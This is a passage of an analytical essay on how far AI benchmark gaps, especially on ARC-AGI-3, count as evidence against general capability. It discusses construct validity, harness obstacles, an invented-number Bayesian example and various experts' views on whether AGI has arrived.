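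He wisely applied that conclusion only to networks of the kind tested. In a footnote he mentions that Christina Funke and colleagues had found a design that solved the problem, though by inefficient brute force. Their later paper, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), also reports that feedback mechanisms, which others had thought necessary for such visual reasoning, might not be. The nine networks failed a fair test, which is good evidence about them but much weaker evidence about neural networks in general.

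A defender of AI could misuse the distinction by blaming every failure on an obstacle that hides the model's ability. That explanation is useful only if testers can remove the obstacle, and it fails if the score then stays the same. OpenAI removed such an obstacle when it restored GPT-5.6 Sol's memory, and the model's score tripled.

It can also be unclear whether something is an obstacle to an ability or part of it. If good note-taking is part of general intelligence, as ARC Prize believes, a model that loses track of a game because it took poor notes has shown a real weakness. A customer might not care about the distinction, because an ability that never shows up in the work doesn't help them.

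### Whether the test measures the ability

Even a fair failure on a benchmark counts against general capability only if the benchmark measures general capability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as how well a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. With a team of 29 experts, they reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Most (78.2%) had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

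One requirement is that the tasks cover the important parts of the ability. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole. Failing a test of one part can still refute a claim that a system has all of them, but it doesn't show whether the system has the others.

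A benchmark should measure the ability it is meant to test and as little else as possible. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a set format, which can be difficult in itself. Claude 2's SWE-bench score in 2023, for example, partly reflected its trouble with the patch format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills such as format-following separately from the main task.

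Tests of the same ability should also agree with each other, and agree less with tests of different abilities. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains them with a latent factor model, which in its usual form is

score of model i on benchmark j = λⱼ × θᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark score depends on that ability, and εᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score, such as a quirk of the format. If λⱼ is small, a model with high ability can still score badly on the benchmark.

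Astra's launch gives a rough check on whether a gap on ARC-AGI-3 reflects general capability. In the Standard harness, Astra closed more than half the gap between Sol's score and 100%. If that gap had mainly reflected a lack of general capability, Astra should also have done much better than Sol on other broad tests. But The Next Web reports that both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that Astra ranked lower than Sol on workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

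These results suggest that much of Sol's gap was specific to the games or the harness. But they cover only one pair of models, and the index may have been flawed. Artificial Analysis released a new version of it with harder tasks the day after the results came out.

### Failures and passes are not symmetrical

The claim that a system can do everything people can do is universal, so one sound counterexample refutes it. Passing more tests can't prove it, because there is always another task to try. A pass is evidence only of the abilities the test requires, which can be fewer than its designers thought. For example, one small network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 although it can process only grids.

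A benchmark gap shows only that a system isn't fully general, and the system could still be better than people at most things. The gap also doesn't identify the missing ability, since a player can lose a game through bad exploration, bad planning or a misread grid.

A faulty test makes both passes and failures unreliable. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) review OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified and argue that it weakens the evidence for general intelligence in machines but is not itself evidence against it. They are right, and the audit also gives a reason to doubt low scores, because many of the faulty tests rejected correct repairs.

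### A worked example

Most benchmark gaps are some evidence against general capability, but not proof. Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much a gap should change someone's mind. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that before a test there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain ability, such as learning the rules of an unfamiliar game. A model without the ability would get a low score 95% of the time, and a model with it only 10% of the time. The model gets a low score. The chance that it has the ability is now

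(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095, or about 10%

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the harness hides the ability, for instance by deleting the model's notes. If it does, a low score is 95% likely even for a model that has the ability. The overall chance that such a model gets a low score is

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.355

Because the two starting chances are equal, they cancel out, and the chance that the model has the ability is

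0.355 / (0.355 + 0.95) ≈ 0.27, or about 27%

The low score still counts against the model, but the doubt about the harness has nearly tripled the chance that the ability is there. The same method covers other cases:

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% |
| One low score, fair harness | 10% |
| One low score, doubtful harness | 27% |
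| Two low scores, both in the same doubtful harness | 24% |
| Two low scores, in two harnesses with separate 30% chances of hiding the ability | 12% |
| One high score, doubtful harness | 93% |
| One high score, fair harness, but a 30% chance of training that makes a high score 90% likely without the ability | 75% |

Repeating the test in the same harness hardly helps, because the same fault could spoil both results. Repeating it in a different harness helps much more. The last two rows show that a harness that hides ability barely weakens a high score as evidence, whereas training on similar tasks weakens it a lot. Someone who doubts a low score should therefore check the harness first, and someone who doubts a high score should check the training data.

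The example treats the ability as all or nothing, but real abilities come in degrees. It also depends on the 30%, which people are likely to dispute. Before OpenAI's experiment in July 2026, an outsider might reasonably have put the chance of a serious harness problem in ARC-AGI-3 much lower.

### Positions on whether AGI has arrived

ARC Prize treats each version of its benchmark as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. On this view, a low score shows that AI lacks some capability, and a high score shows only that this particular gap has closed. When Astra reached 99.9%, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

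This position is consistent but more modest than some of the foundation's earlier claims. *ARC Prize 2024* described generalising to new tasks as "the essence of intelligence" and ARC-AGI-1 as the most important unsolved AI benchmark. If a test measured the essence of intelligence, a nearly perfect score would be strong evidence of intelligence. The residual-gap view is easier to defend because it requires each test to capture only one part of intelligence.

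OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might decide in a few years that AGI arrived with this model. He personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Earlier in the year, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quoted him as expecting a system that is still uneven but can do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. By that standard, a gap in office work would matter much more than a gap in a grid game. Live Science reports that Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that run across several applications.

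Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the launch. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or further evidence, so the claim can't be tested against any benchmark. When he made a similar claim earlier in 2026, he defined AGI as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but conceded that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the claim. Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

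Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long recommended. For him, the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects many failures on open-ended tasks and the best results where a computer can check the answers. His paper with Quattrociocchi and Capraro argues more generally that success on individual, often well-known tasks is not sufficient evidence of flexible competence in new situations. That is logically correct, but it is less convincing as a description of ARC-AGI-3, whose official games are unpublished and meant to be new to the model.

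Landgrebe and Smith go further and argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Human intelligence, they say, is the product of a complex system that keeps changing and has no stable pattern to learn. Machine learning works reliably only when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. They illustrate the difficulty with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round:

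(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

But a single player who keeps going can expect to shrink by about 5% a round:

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

A process like this is called non-ergodic because the average over many cases differs from what happens to one case over time. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic in a much more complicated way, so that nobody could build an adequate model of them.

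The argument shows at most that a model's past success doesn't guarantee its future success. The same is true of people, who often manage well enough. Landgrebe and Smith's use of SWE-Bench Pro is also out of date. The launch score of about 23%, which they present as what happens when models face code they haven't seen, came from the public tasks. The best score on those tasks had reached 80% by July 2026, three months before their article. Agents have also done well on Snowflake's private code. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that their main argument doesn't depend on benchmarks, which also means that no benchmark score will settle it.

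Others describe AI capability as "jagged", an idea the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied to models that solve hard mathematical problems but struggle with some very simple ones. If capability is jagged, a gap on one benchmark predicts little about a model's other abilities. Kimi K3's results are consistent with this view, since it matches Astra on SWE-Bench Pro V2 but is far behind it on ARC-AGI-2.

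*ARC-AGI-3* calls the label imprecise. It argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a subject and exact feedback on their answers, and that human reasoning has no such limits. The claim about models leads to a useful prediction, that gaps will last longest where answers are hard to check. The claim about humans is overstated. METR's contractors were much slower than maintainers on the same software tasks, so people's problem solving also depends heavily on what they already know.

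### Moving the goalposts

When a model passes a test that critics had used against AI, the critics seem to propose a harder one. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), an article from a consulting firm, accuses Marcus of doing this. It says he helped develop a published definition of AGI but then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. If the requirements exceed what ordinary people can do, they don't test premise 1, and failing them is not evidence that a system falls short of human generality.

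The usual reply is that a new test doesn't have to mean a new standard. A driving examiner who adds a motorway section hasn't changed what it means to drive well. ARC Prize has some grounds for this reply, since it used the same definition of AGI at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and after Astra's result, and it says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In its technical paper, it calls the residual gap a moving target by definition. Quattrociocchi and colleagues instead accuse others of lowering the standard by redefining AGI as high benchmark scores or economically useful work. Huang's two declarations are open to the same suspicion, since he relied on a modest definition for the first and gave no definition for the second.

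The charge of moving the goalposts is fair when critics present a test as decisive and drop it after a model passes, but not when they said beforehand that passing was only a necessary condition. Critics who keep adding necessary conditions should still say what would satisfy them. On the residual-gap view, a natural answer is that the gap will have closed when designers keep looking for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI but can no longer find any. That condition is demanding, but a system could meet it.

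### What past gaps predict about the next one

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* read too much into a current gap. In March 2026, it reported best AI scores of 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 13% on a preview of ARC-AGI-3 that had only a few games. It took the gap as evidence of "persistent fundamental limitations" and concluded that all current learning methods accumulate capabilities instead of developing real intelligence. Within eight months, systems had scored over 95% on both benchmarks. They may have succeeded partly through heavy practice on similar tasks, which would still be accumulation, but that is a different claim, and the gap no longer supports it.

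Part of any gap between human and AI scores at a benchmark's launch would close even if models stopped improving. *ARC Prize 2025* says that every version of ARC aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and choosing tasks this way exaggerates the gap. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 candidate tasks. It fails 50, and the designers build their benchmark from those, so its score at launch is 0%. If the unchanged model tries the same tasks again, it should pass about half. Real designers use several models and many attempts, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

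Publicity also helps to close gaps, because companies have a reason to improve their scores on a famous benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. The gap on the benchmark may then close faster than the gap in the underlying ability. This may partly explain why o3 scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1.

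Judging by past benchmarks, a low score at launch is weak evidence that the score will still be low two years later if the tasks are short, self-contained and scorable by computer, and large companies care about the result. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model came close to beating it, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. Anyone who claims that the next such gap will last needs a reason to think it differs from the earlier ones.

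The gaps that closed were mostly on tasks that computers could score, so they can't show how quickly models will improve at work that needs human judgement. In METR's November 2026 update, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Most people couldn't do well on either in a 90-minute session, so a gap on such a test would no longer count against general capability on the grounds that ordinary people can do the tasks.

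### When a gap is strong evidence

A gap is strong evidence that a system lacks an ability when most of these conditions hold:

- People took the same test under similar conditions, and the human score is an average that the choice of tasks did not guarantee.
- Reviewers have checked the tasks and the grading, including whether the tests reject correct answers.
- The system still fails when testers change the harness, the format and the budget, and when they use the settings its customers use.
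- The system can do the side tasks, such as reading the grid and replying in the right format.
- It also fails other tests of the same ability, including some that nobody chose because models had failed them.
- The conclusion is about the system tested, and not about every system built by similar methods.

Meeting some of these conditions can change the size of a gap as well as how much it counts against general capability. GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score was 92 points below the 100% listed for humans. On the public games, with its memory restored, Sol scored only about 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. The second comparison relies on OpenAI's own figures, but its two scores are more comparable than the official ones.
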